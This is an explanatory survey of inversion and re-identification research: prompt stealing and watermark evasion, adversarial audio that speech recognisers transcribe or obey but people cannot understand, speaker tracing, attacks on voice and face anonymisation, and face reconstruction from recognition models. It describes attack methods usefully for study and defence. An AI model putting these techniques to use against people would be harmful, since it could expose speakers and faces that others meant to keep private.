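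Deng and colleagues concentrate the change on modifiers that are both rare and important to the picture. This had little effect against PromptThief. Image similarity dropped from 0.89 to 0.86 when the seller knew the attack and to 0.85 when the seller did not. Similarity returned to 0.88 after PromptThief had trained on protected pictures. Deng and colleagues explain that the attack can replace a hidden modifier with another of similar meaning. Ye and colleagues similarly found that random noise stopped their attack only when the noise was strong.

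Deng and colleagues prefer their second defence, a watermark meant to reveal theft rather than prevent it. The procedure they set out only trains a detector to recognise the visual traces of the protected modifiers, although they describe the watermark as a signature in the picture's features. The detector was right in 95% of cases with PromptStealer and 89% with PromptThief, and cropping the pictures lowered these figures to 86% and 77%.

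They then rewarded PromptThief for avoiding detection, and detection accuracy fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This contradicts the paper's claim that the watermark remains reliable when attackers adapt to it. The paper doesn't report image similarity for this version of PromptThief, so its images may have become worse as it learned to evade the detector.

A detector of this kind also cannot distinguish a thief from somebody who chose the same modifiers independently. Deng and colleagues reduce the risk of false accusations by protecting only rare modifiers. However, none of the pictures they used as innocent examples contained the protected styles, so their accuracy figures do not show how often the detector would flag an honest artist who works in the same style.

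## Whisper used to produce speech from a transcript

Park also searched for a sound that the speech recogniser Whisper-Large-V3 would transcribe as a given sentence. The search found a spectrogram that Whisper transcribed exactly as intended, but the sound made from it looked like noise when plotted. This fits older evidence that recognisers can transcribe sounds that people can't understand, although Park's test is weaker. Researchers have obtained much better sound by combining a recogniser or classifier with a prior for speech.

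### From "you" to the target sentence

Park filled all 384,000 cells of the spectrogram with Gaussian noise. AdamW then adjusted the cells to reduce the cross-entropy between Whisper's output and the target, "A red apple on a wooden table". Park recorded Whisper's transcript at five points:

| Step | Tokens | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | "you" |
| 750 | 113 | blank |
| 1,500 | 62 | "red apple on a wooden table" |
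| 2,250 | 22 | blank |
| 3,000 | 8 | "A red apple on a wooden table." |

Eight tokens is the expected number for seven words and a full stop. At step 1,500, Whisper produced 62 tokens for six words, which should need about six, so most of the tokens left no visible text. Park does not say what those tokens were.

The transcript may have disappeared again at step 2,250 because the loss, as with BLIP, scores each token as if all the earlier ones were correct. When Whisper transcribes freely, each token depends on the ones it has already produced, so a wrong first token can make the rest of the transcript wrong even when the loss is low. Park gives no loss values that could confirm this.

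The same loss makes the search easier. After "on a wooden", the word "table" is fairly likely in English whatever the audio contains, so the spectrogram only has to provide part of the evidence for it.

### Stock phrases for sounds without speech

The "you" at step 0 is probably a stock response to audio without speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran the same version of Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, including everyday noises, white noise and silence (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of these outputs, "thanks for watching" made up 10.32%, and "you" was the sixth most common at 2.24%. Barański and colleagues trace many of the phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

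In a test with 200 sounds cut or repeated to fixed lengths, Whisper produced words for 11.6% of the 10-second clips and 62.3% of the 30-second clips. Park's spectrogram also represents 30 seconds of audio, but random numbers in a spectrogram differ from a recording of random noise.

Barański and colleagues also describe looping, in which Whisper repeats the same text over and over, and found it in 9.1% of the outputs that contained words. They discarded transcripts made up only of symbols, punctuation or spaces, so Whisper evidently produces those too. A loop of spaces or other invisible tokens would explain Park's blank transcript of 113 tokens, though Park would have to print the tokens to confirm this.

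Recent work suggests this tendency is hard to remove. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) attributes it to the model's weights rather than to the program that turns its probabilities into text. In its tests, the unmodified large-v3 produced text for 61.9% of silent inputs and words for 99.9% of real recordings without voices. The best retrained version lowered these figures to 2.4% and 47.8% and also recognised more of the spoken phrases. Another version produced words for about 7% of the recordings without voices, but it recovered 29.2% of the spoken phrases.

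The problem is much rarer in ordinary use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contain text with no basis in the recording, and that long pauses make this more likely.

A plausible transcript is therefore weak evidence of speech in Park's experiment. However, stock phrases cannot explain the final sentence. Whisper is unlikely to output a sentence about a red apple by default, so the search must have put something into the spectrogram that Whisper responds to.

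### From sound to spectrogram and back

Speech recognisers compute a log-mel spectrogram in several steps. Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion*, describe a typical version:

1. Cut the sound wave into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new window every 10 milliseconds.
2. Split each window into its frequencies with a Fourier transform. This gives every frequency a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave starts.
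3. Discard the phases.
4. Add neighbouring frequencies together into mel bands.
5. Take the logarithm.

Whisper's input spectrogram has 3,000 columns for 30 seconds of audio, or one window every 10 milliseconds. To turn the spectrogram back into sound, a program undoes the logarithm, spreads each band back over its frequencies and then searches for suitable phases.

Park used the Griffin-Lim algorithm from 1984 for the phases. It starts with a guess, often random phases, and builds a sound from them and the wanted magnitudes. It then computes the spectrogram of this sound, keeps the new phases, puts the wanted magnitudes back and builds the next sound. If |S(x)| stands for the magnitudes of the sound x, and M for the wanted magnitudes, each round lowers or at least does not raise the error

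E(x) = sum over all cells of (|S(x)| − M)²

If M comes from a real recording, at least one sound matches it exactly, although the algorithm may not find it. A free search may produce an M that no sound matches exactly.

This is because the windows overlap. Take three neighbouring windows that cover 0 to 25, 10 to 35 and 20 to 45 milliseconds. If the first and third are silent, the sound is silent from 0 to 45 milliseconds, so the second must be silent too. No recording can therefore have a loud column between two silent ones. But Park's search could change every cell independently, and nothing in its loss would have prevented this or milder contradictions of the same kind. When such a contradiction occurs, Griffin-Lim can only produce a sound whose spectrogram differs from the one the search found.

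Park gave Whisper the optimised spectrograms, not the sounds made from them. The preprint's abstract mentions a recogniser "transcribing optimized audio accurately", but the experiment shows this only for the spectrograms. Park could have tested the finished sound by computing a new spectrogram from it and giving that to Whisper. If Whisper still produced the sentence, this would show that Whisper can transcribe speech from a real sound that seems to be noise. If it did not, the optimised spectrogram might not correspond to any sound.

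Griffin-Lim alone probably did not turn clear speech into noise. Chorowski and colleagues used it as one stage in reconstructing speech from a recogniser with only 80 frequency bands, and their best results were easy to understand. In a final stage, they adjusted the sound wave directly and computed the spectrogram from it at every step, which avoided spectrograms that no sound could produce.

### What the PESQ scores measure

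Park judged the sounds from waveform plots, which "visually confirm the persistent chaotic noise", and reported no listening test. A plot can show that a sound lacks the usual rhythm of syllables and pauses, but it is a poor way to tell whether a noisy recording contains words.

The only numerical evidence comes from PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a standard for telephone speech from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2001). PESQ compares a transmitted recording with the clean original and predicts the average rating that listeners would give it. *Mapping function for transforming P.862 raw result scores to MOS-LQO* (ITU, 2003) states that the first version's raw scores range from −0.5 to 4.5 and converts them to the scale of listeners' ratings. A later version covers a wider range of frequencies.

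Park measured PESQ for three kinds of sentence over 1,000 steps. The score for an emotive sentence was 1.03 throughout. For a declarative sentence, it fell from 1.06 to 1.03. For a complex sentence, it rose from 1.02 to 1.11 at step 500, then fell back to 1.02.

Voran (2021), in *Measuring Speech Quality of System Input while Observing only System Output*, provides a useful comparison for the wideband version. He scored white noise against real speech and obtained 1.04, whereas speech compared with itself reached 4.64. If Park used the wideband version, even the best score covers only about 2% of that range:

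(1.11 − 1.04) / (4.64 − 1.04) ≈ 0.02

*WAWEnets* (Catellier and Voran, 2020) gives 1.02 as the lower end of the scale, so a score slightly below 1.04 is not unusual. By this measure, the optimised sounds were about as far from the reference as noise would be.

Park does not name the PESQ version, though. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found differences of up to 1.86 between raw and wideband scores for the same sounds. On the raw scale, a score of 1.02 would be almost a third of the way up. Park probably used the wideband version, because it is the most widely used and because scores that hardly move from 1.03 look like the bottom of a scale.

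Even on that interpretation, the scores cannot show that the sounds were unintelligible. PESQ predicts quality, and unpleasant speech can still be understandable. PESQ also needs a reference recording, which a written target does not have. Park must have chosen or generated one but does not identify it. A clear recording of the same sentence in another voice and at another speed could also score badly, because it would not match the reference.

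The scores may also have been taken too early. They stop at step 1,000, but in the red-apple run Whisper's transcript was still blank at step 750 and correct only at step 3,000. Park gives no transcripts for the three scored sentences, so their sounds may come from searches that had not yet succeeded.

PESQ is also a questionable choice for this kind of sound. Aalto University's *Objective estimators for perceptual quality* warns that it can be unreliable for distortions it wasn't designed to assess, particularly those from processing a spectrogram. The ITU deleted the standard as out of date on 5 January 2024 and refers users to its successor, POLQA, though Torcoli and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2018.

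PESQ scores can also mislead in the other direction. In most of the comparisons by Torcoli and colleagues, PESQ agreed fairly well with listeners, with correlations of at least 0.73, but the correlation fell to 0.28 in a test that included a system optimised for PESQ. CLIP similarity has the same weakness after a search that maximises it. Park, however, did not optimise PESQ.

### Hidden voice commands

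The better evidence that machines and people can disagree about speech comes from real sounds and real listeners. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, asked whether a device could obey a spoken command that its owner would not understand. They distorted three commands, played them to two phones with Google's recogniser, and paid people online to write down what they heard:

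| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Overall, the phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands and people understood 41%. The researchers had no access to the recogniser's internals in this test. The result for "Call 911" surprised them, because they had thought the distorted version was unintelligible. It is hard to judge one's own recordings when one already knows what they say, as the researchers did. The phrase is also very familiar to Americans.

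In a second test, they used an open-source recogniser, CMU Sphinx, whose internals they knew. When a loudspeaker played one of the resulting commands to a microphone, Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts. People transcribed such commands 377 times and got the meaning right only once, compared with 74% of the time for normal speech.

The researchers then placed a distorted phrase between two ordinary spoken ones. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe the middle part, so most apparently did not take it for speech. This is much stronger evidence than Park's plots because it comes from actual audio, which the recogniser decoded through a microphone, and from listeners who did not know the text.

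Knowing the text can change what a listener hears. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues tested unintelligible commands on 12 speech and speaker recognition models, seven of them commercial. Their website doesn't give the wording of the sample commands, because listeners can understand the audio as soon as they know the words. Anyone who played Park's sounds to listeners would likewise have to avoid mentioning the red apple beforehand.

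Abdullah and colleagues relied on the fact that a recogniser can extract similar features from different sounds. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) reports that recognisers of the time could match people at transcribing meaningful speech but, because of this similarity, not at distinguishing it from meaningless sounds.

*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated both kinds of test on newer recognisers and found them more robust to the commands from 2016, which were also still partly intelligible to people. None of the models it tested recognised commands with randomly shifted phases, a distortion of the kind used in 2019. New sounds made for a new recogniser might still work, since the old ones were made for other systems.

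The Whisper studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a current recogniser still often produces text from sounds without speech, but the text was mostly stock phrases that nobody had chosen. Carlini and colleagues made a recogniser produce a particular command, which is much closer to what Park attempted.

### Adding a prior for speech

Park concludes from the noise that Whisper "completely lacks the implicit generative potential" to make coherent sound. But the search used no prior, and image searches without a prior also produce noise, even when the same model can guide a better search.

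Chorowski and colleagues had already obtained intelligible speech from a recogniser by gradient descent. They fed a recording to a 13-layer network, noted the activations in one layer, and searched for a sound that produced the same activations. Sounds recovered from the early layers were clear, and the speaker was easy to identify. Listeners could still tell the speaker's sex in sounds recovered from the tenth layer, the last convolutional one. Sounds recovered from the two layers just before the output were barely intelligible and no longer preserved the speaker's voice. Such sounds are related to model metamers, which are inputs that a network treats as the same but people may not.

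The experiment does not show that a transcript is enough to produce speech, because the target came from a real recording and contained far more information than a written sentence. The later layers had already dropped much of what makes speech sound natural, which suggests why a transcript is a hard place to start.

The researchers then added a simple prior, requiring the early layers to show the same average patterns as real speech from a chosen speaker, while the later layers had to match the words of another recording. This produced the other recording's words in roughly the chosen speaker's voice. A few seconds of speech were enough to capture recognisable features of the voice, but the search took several thousand steps and the sound quality was fairly low.

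Diffusion models offer a stronger prior. If x is a sound or spectrogram and y is the wanted text, Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The first term on the right comes from a model trained on speech and points towards more natural speech, and the second comes from a recogniser and points towards the right words. Park's search minimised cross-entropy, which is −log p(y | x), so it followed only the second term. Using both terms is called classifier guidance, which *Guided-TTS* (2021) applied to text-to-speech.

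*Creating Personalized Synthetic Voices from Post-Glossectomy Speech with Guided Diffusion Models* (2023) used guidance to help people whose speech had changed after tongue surgery. A diffusion model trained on a patient's speech reproduces the voice but also the unclear articulation. A classifier identifies the speech sounds in the output, and its gradient steers the output towards clearer versions of those sounds. If the classifier was trained on healthy speakers, this should improve the articulation while the diffusion model preserves the voice.

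For speech, it is possible to test whether the trained generator alone is responsible for the result, an objection that also applies to images. Chorowski and colleagues mention that a speech generator without any text to follow produces babble. If it produced "a red apple on a wooden table" only when Whisper guided it, the natural sound would come from the generator and the choice of words from Whisper. Listeners who did not know the sentence could write down what they heard, and a different recogniser could check the transcript.

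In the most recent of these studies, *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation*, Makarov and Gerkmann (2026) made the trained generator much smaller. They kept a speech classifier's weights fixed and trained only a small attached network, which reuses the classifier's activations to remove noise from log-mel spectrograms. They report high speech quality with less memory and computation than two separate models need. A classifier can therefore hold much of what a speech generator requires, which counts against Park's general conclusion. But the added network also learned from speech, and the classifier had been trained to work with noisy spectrograms, so the study does not show that unmodified Whisper could do the same.

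## Text and voice recovered from synthetic speech

In the last experiment, Park searched for text that would make the speech synthesiser Chatterbox produce a given recording. The search returned fragments and symbols, although a speech recogniser can usually transcribe the words from the recording. It is harder to identify who spoke into a program that replaces one person's voice with another's. Trained networks can often do this, but only if they have a recording of the right person for comparison.

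### Park's search for the text

Chatterbox represents each token of its text by an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Park filled 23 embeddings with Gaussian noise and adjusted them with AdamW. The target was a recording, about 2.2 seconds long (53,248 audio samples), of "A red apple on a wooden table". The loss measured the difference between the mel spectrograms of the target and Chatterbox's output.

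Every 250 steps, Park looked up the vocabulary token nearest to each embedding. These are five of the 23:

| Embedding | Steps 0 and 250 | Cosine | Steps 500 to 1,000 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | % | 0.1023 | ca | 0.0940 |
| 5 | fr | 0.1074 | wh | 0.1140 |
| 7 | su | 0.0967 | su | 0.0930 |
| 11 | all | 0.0926 | ven | 0.0790 |
| 14 | that | 0.0842 | ent | 0.0897 |

Other embeddings were closest to punctuation marks, phonetic symbols, or tags for a sniff and a meow. The 23 cosines averaged 0.097 at step 0, when the embeddings were pure noise, and still averaged 0.097 at the end. As with FLUX.1, the lookup therefore did no better than chance.

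The timing of the changes is odd. Each of the 23 cosines was the same to four decimal places at steps 0 and 250, and stayed the same from step 500 onwards, but nearly all the tokens changed between steps 250 and 500. Gradient descent normally changes every number a little at each step. Perhaps no gradient reached the embeddings for most of the run. AdamW would then only shrink all the numbers in the same proportion, which leaves cosines unchanged. Chatterbox contains a language model, and such models usually choose one discrete token after another, which blocks the gradient unless the program works around it. A blocked gradient would not explain the sudden change before step 500, so Park may also have recorded the results incorrectly.

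The lookup was probably fairer than the one for FLUX.1. If Park adjusted the embeddings that Chatterbox uses for its input tokens, the correct sentence's embedding at every position would have a cosine of 1 with its own token. But a search over soft prompts may not find those embeddings, because an embedding can work well and still be nearest to an irrelevant word.

Park plots the sounds but gives no figure for how closely they matched the target, so it is unclear whether the search found a working input. Park does not say whether Chatterbox produced the target, and if it did not, there may be no working input. The loss may also have penalised correct text, since the same sentence spoken slightly faster no longer lines up with the target's spectrogram. Park's conclusion that Chatterbox's internal representation of text is hard to invert therefore does not follow from the nonsense tokens.

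### A score that never moved

Park scored the recovered text with BERTScore, which uses a language model to give every token in two texts an embedding that depends on its context. It matches each token with the most similar one in the other text:

P = average, over the recovered tokens, of the highest cosine with any reference token

R = average, over the reference tokens, of the highest cosine with any recovered token

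BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

P falls if the recovered text contains irrelevant words, and R falls if it leaves something out. Because the comparison uses embeddings, "sofa" can get credit for matching "couch".

Park's scores were 0.7607 for clean speech, 0.7314 for difficult acoustics and 0.7401 for a noisy mixture. None changed between steps 0 and 100. In the red-apple run, the nearest tokens were still the same at step 250, so the scoring probably stopped before the recovered text changed.

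The tokens at step 0 came from random noise, so arbitrary fragments score about 0.76 on this test. A score of 0.76 therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the text was right. We also cannot tell from these scores whether a longer search would have improved the text.

### Transcribing the recording

Park used Whisper to transcribe each recording and took the transcript as the reference text for calculating BERTScore. The experiment therefore relied on a speech recogniser for the text that the search was supposed to find.

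The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / (words actually spoken)

*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a word error rate of 1.85%, or about one error in 54 words, for one recogniser on clean recordings of people reading audiobooks. This is only a rough guide to synthetic speech, which is often free of background noise and so easier to recognise, but may also contain mispronounced names or skipped words.

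Someone could deliberately make a recording hard to transcribe. Panariello and colleagues added adversarial noise to speech for another purpose, and at its strongest the noise raised this recogniser's error rate to 29.6%. A different recogniser had an error rate of only 6.6% on the same recordings, and informal listening suggested that the noise was no more noticeable than a version that barely affected the transcripts. A second recogniser or a human listener would therefore recover most of the words.

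A transcript does not always match what the user typed. "Stephen" and "Steven" sound the same, as do "12" and "twelve". Users sometimes misspell a word on purpose to correct its pronunciation, but a recogniser will normally restore the usual spelling. Pauses and intonation give only partial evidence of punctuation. If the synthesiser accepts instructions such as "speak sadly", a listener may hear the sadness but cannot tell how the user worded the instruction, or whether the sadness came from the reference voice instead.

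For most purposes, however, only the spoken words matter. Transcription recovers the original text in that sense, and Park's failed search is not evidence that synthetic speech conceals it.

### How programs compare voices

A text-to-speech system imitates the voice in a reference recording. The words in its output do not identify the speaker, but someone who knows the speaker may recognise the voice. They would still not be able to tell which recording the user supplied.

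Unlike synthesis from text, voice conversion starts with a real person, the source speaker, saying the words, and makes them sound like a target speaker. *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 fraud in which an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about HK$200 million after a video call with impostors who used this technique. Investigators in such a case want to identify the source speaker, whose own voice the listener never hears.

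A speaker-recognition network computes an embedding, or voiceprint, V(x) from a recording x. Training gives recordings of the same person similar embeddings, whatever they are saying. The program averages the embeddings of a few reference recordings of each known person i to obtain a template vᵢ. It then compares a new recording with all the templates:

speaker = the i with the highest cos(V(x), vᵢ)

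This rule always returns a name, even if the speaker is not on the list, so the program accepts a match only if the cosine exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong people accepted but increases the number of correct matches rejected. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted equals the percentage of same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected.

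Guessing gives an EER of 50%. For unaltered speech, *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports an average of 3.29%.

### Tracing the source speaker

Voice conversion programs separate the words from the voice imperfectly, so traces of the source speaker remain in the converted speech. *Identifying Source Speakers for Voice Conversion based Spoofing Attacks* (2022) trained networks to recognise the source speaker from these traces. When the same program had converted both the training and the test speech, the equal error rate was between 6.5% and 24.2%, depending on the program. The networks did much worse on speech from conversion programs not used in training.

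*The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition organised to test this more broadly. Participants' systems had to decide whether two converted recordings came from the same source speaker. The competition used 16 conversion methods but provided training speech for only eight of them. The test had 40 source speakers and 40 target speakers.

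The organisers made half of the same-source pairs and half of the different-source pairs share a target voice, so a system that recognised only the target voice would do no better than guessing.

Their own baseline network had an average EER of about 20.6%, with large differences between methods:

| Conversion method | Training speech provided | EER |
|---|---|---|
| TriAAN-VC | yes | 6.7% |
| AGAIN-VC | yes | 9.8% |
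| SigVC | yes | 32.9% |
| LVC-VC | no | 9.5% |
| Diff-HierVC | no | 20.4% |
| DiffVC | no | 45.4% |

The average was 14.3% for the eight methods with training speech and 26.9% for the others. A network trained on AGAIN-VC alone reached 9.0% on that method but at least 35.7% on every other. Different methods evidently leave different traces, and some leave little that the baseline could use. The winning entry, described in *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024), lowered the average to 16.8%.

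Zhang and colleagues' program, TRIDENT, adds two helper networks to the one that looks for the source speaker. One learns to identify the conversion method and passes what it finds to the main network. The other learns to recognise the target voice and is needed only during training, where it adds a term to the loss:

loss = speaker-recognition error + 0.1 × (average cosine for converted speech − average cosine for genuine speech)

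Both cosines compare the embedding from the main network with the one from the target-voice network. For converted speech, the term pushes the two embeddings apart so that the main network's embedding excludes the target voice. Genuine speech has only one speaker, so the term pulls them together.

Zhang and colleagues tested TRIDENT on seven conversion methods and 40 speakers who were not in the training data, with three reference recordings of each. The table shows how often the right person ranked first. ECAPA-TDNN is an ordinary speaker-recognition network, and Revelio is an earlier tracing program:

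| Speech | ECAPA-TDNN | Revelio | TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.8% | 93.1% | 98.5% |
| AGAIN-VC | 10.9% | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Diff-HierVC | 9.5% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| FreeVC | 6.3% | 86.2% | 93.7% |
| VQVC | 4.8% | 64.5% | 83.4% |
| BNE-Seq2seqMoL | 1.7% | 61.0% | 77.4% |

Across all seven methods, TRIDENT ranked the right person first in 91.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.2%. After the speech had passed through a real telephone call, it still ranked the right person first in 79.1% of cases on average.

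These results look far better than those of the 2024 challenge, but the task was easier. TRIDENT was trained on speech from all seven methods, and it compared converted speech with genuine recordings instead of with other converted speech. Zhang and colleagues reported that when they left four methods out of the training data, the right person was among the top five of 40 candidates 93.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

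A longer list of suspects also makes the right person harder to identify. For the four methods that Zhang and colleagues tested with both 40 and 100 speakers, the right person came first 95.5% of the time with 40 speakers and 81.5% with 100. Some of the drop may come from the added recordings, since accuracy on unaltered speech fell too. TRIDENT was right 79.8% of the time in the 40-speaker test when it had one reference recording per person instead of three.

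TRIDENT recovers the source speaker's identity but not their recording. If investigators have no recording of that speaker to match, they can only keep the voiceprint and compare it with new suspects later. By contrast, trying to reconstruct speakers from a recognition model's weights is a form of training-data inversion.

### Attacks on voice anonymisation

The same methods can expose people who change their voices for privacy. A voice anonymiser converts speech to the voice of a pseudo-speaker, who may not exist, and is meant to preserve the words and emotion. Since 2020, the VoicePrivacy challenges have measured how well this works through attempts to identify the original speakers. Here a higher EER means better privacy, and 50% would be perfect.

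The standard test assumes that the attacker can run the same anonymiser and has recordings of the people they are looking for. The attacker then proceeds in three steps:

1. Anonymise a large collection of speech from other people and train a speaker-recognition network on it.
2. Anonymise the reference recordings of the suspects.
3. Compare their embeddings with that of the anonymised recording.

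Anonymising the references puts both sides of the comparison through the same distortion, so the network can learn which differences between speakers remain.

In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) asked participants to improve this attack against seven anonymisers from the 2024 challenge, using training data from 921 speakers. Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its previous value. For six of the seven anonymisers, the best attack adapted an existing speaker-recognition network to anonymised speech by training a small number of additional weights.

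*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) attributes some of the earlier high scores to weak attackers and lists clues that the standard attack did not use, including rhythm and the length of speech sounds. An anonymiser that preserves emotion has to keep some of these clues. The words can also identify the speaker. One team in the attacker challenge trained its system only on text, although it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. Words may be a stronger clue in the test than in ordinary conversation, because the recordings come from audiobooks and different people may be reading different books.

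Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that the best anonymisers still gave moderate protection, with an EER above 25%. The risk to an individual depends on how many people the attacker considers. The final test contained 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. At an EER of 25%, an attacker would accept about 748 correct matches and 5,163 false ones, so about one accepted match in eight would be right. An attacker with a short list of suspects, or several recordings of the same person, could be right much more often.

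The estimate of 25% soon proved too optimistic for some systems. The 2026 challenge introduced an attacker that first trains on a very large amount of converted speech and then on anonymised speech, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026). Panariello and colleagues compared it with the 2024 attacker on two anonymisers, B4 and B5, which had been among the seven. The last column shows the effect of their own defence:

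| Anonymiser | 2024 attacker | 2026 attacker | 2026 attacker, references protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% | 44.5% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% | 47.4% |

The EER for B4 fell by more than half, although the anonymiser had not changed. The EER therefore measures only how well a particular attack works, and a better attack can later identify speakers in recordings that seemed safe at publication.

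Average results also do not show how risk differs between speakers. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers were consistently easy or hard to identify. Each speaker's risk depended strongly on the anonymiser and the attack, so speakers cannot safely infer their own risk from one test.

Panariello and colleagues' defence protects the reference recordings, for example before somebody posts them on social media. It adds a small sound δ that changes how the anonymiser processes the recording:

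maximise over δ the average over time of |h(u + δ) − h(u)|

Here u is the recording and h is the set of features the anonymiser computes from it. Like inversion, the search uses gradient descent on the input, but it moves the features away from their original values instead of towards a target. When an attacker anonymises the protected recording, the result is largely unintelligible and makes a poor reference.

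The table uses a moderate limit on the size of δ. At this limit, the recogniser's word error rate on the protected recordings rose from 1.85% to 7.0% for B4 and to 2.2% for B5. An attacker who knows about the defence can try to clean the recordings first. One cleaning program, which uses a diffusion model trained on speech with adversarial noise, removed almost all of the protection at this limit. The defence also cannot help if the attacker already has an unprotected recording.

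### Prompts for music and sound

There is little published work on recovering the prompts behind generated music or sound effects. *PROVE* (2026) introduces a prompt-inversion method, and almost all the earlier work it reviews deals with images.

A speech recogniser could transcribe the lyrics of a generated song, but an instrumental piece has no words. Its prompt may describe a genre or mood, or list instruments, so recovering it is more like recovering an image prompt than transcribing speech. A program could caption the music, generate new pieces from several versions of the caption and compare them with the target. As with images, a close match would not prove that the program had found the original prompt.

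## Personal data recovered by inversion

Inversion can expose people who write prompts, people whose pictures somebody edits, and people whose faces or voices were in a model's training data. An attacker needs something different in each case:

| What could leak | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details in a prompt | A parent asks for a picture of a named child in a wheelchair outside her school | The generated picture and, for the best methods, access to the generator |
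| A private picture given to an editing or anonymising model | Somebody uploads a portrait and publishes a cartoon version of it | The altered picture and usually the program that altered it, or a secret needed to reverse the change |
| People in the training data | A company trains a face recogniser on photographs of its staff | The model's weights or outputs, and the name or label of the person |

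A picture can reveal only the details of the prompt that affected it. Anyone can see the wheelchair in the parent's picture, but the child's name probably left no trace. As with stolen prompts, a search may also return details the parent never wrote.

### Recovering an edited or anonymised face

An attacker who can run an anonymiser can apply it to many public photographs and train a network to recover the originals from the results. How well this works depends on what the anonymiser leaves in the picture. A light blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so the picture still contains much of the face in altered form. If a black rectangle covers the face, nothing of it remains, and the network can only fill the space with a face that suits the surrounding hair and clothes.

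In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) tested 15 methods of anonymising faces and found that 11 were at least partly reversible. They consider the strongest sign of a flawed method to be a reversed image that resembles the original or allows a face recogniser to identify the person. According to *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), attackers can also often reverse or sidestep stylisation, such as turning a portrait into a drawing or painting. The paper instead proposes masking the face before sending the portrait to an editing service, then putting the original face back into the edited picture. The service never receives the face, but the method works only for portrait-style edits that leave the face unchanged.

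Some anonymisers are reversible by design. *G2Face* (2024) uses a network G that takes a picture and an identity embedding, which describes whose face it is. To anonymise the picture X, the program supplies a random embedding e′. To recover it, the program supplies the embedding e of the original face:

Y = G(X, e′)

X̂ = G(Y, e)

The output Y keeps the hairstyle, expression and background, but restoring the identity also takes the face embedding e, so an outsider who has only Y cannot restore it this way. Someone who has e can identify the person by comparing it with the embeddings of known faces, without recovering the image, though recovery also gives them a picture of the person.

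*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) measured how often face recognisers match altered faces to the right people, with each recogniser's threshold set so that 0.1% of pairs of different people would pass. Three recognisers matched between 91% and 99.6% of unaltered faces, but only 0.1% to 1.7% of faces anonymised by three earlier methods, including G2Face. The paper's own method recovered faces accurately enough to identify people again. One earlier method, iFADIT, did not, and another, RiDDLE, needed additional data.

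These recoveries show that a system can hide a face from a recogniser and still let someone reconstruct it. They do not show that an outsider could do so, because the systems are meant to restore the face for authorised viewers. A low match rate on the anonymised picture does not prove that the face is safe, since an attacker may reverse the anonymisation before running the recogniser.

A face recogniser can also help to restore a blurred face if its training data included the person. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart outline such an attack in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). Unlike their main attack, which needs no picture, it uses the blurred picture to guide a search for a face that the recogniser can identify.

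### Faces from a recognition model

Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether somebody with a face recogniser and a person's name could find out what that person looks like. Their work became the first well-known case of training-data inversion for images. They used 400 black-and-white photographs, ten for each of 40 people. They trained on seven photographs of each person and kept three for testing.

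A recogniser gives every known person a confidence, which is the probability that the photograph shows them. The attack starts with an all-black picture and uses gradient descent to minimise

c(x) = 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the confidence for the chosen name. The attacker has no target photograph. The name alone sets the goal, and any resemblance to the person has to come from the model.

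The researchers tried three networks. The simplest, softmax regression, calculates a score for each person by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The other two had one or two additional layers. To test the reconstructions, they hired people online and showed them each reconstruction with five real photographs. The participants had to pick the photograph of the same person or answer that the person was not there. These photographs had not been in the training data, so participants had to recognise the person rather than match a copied picture.

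With softmax regression, participants answered correctly 75% of the time overall and picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was present. Guessing among six answers would be right about 17% of the time. Participants did worse with the two deeper networks, but still at least twice as well as guessing.

The mathematics of softmax regression shows why it is so easy to invert. Each person k has one weight per pixel, so the weights wₖ can themselves be displayed as a picture. The gradient of the log-confidence is

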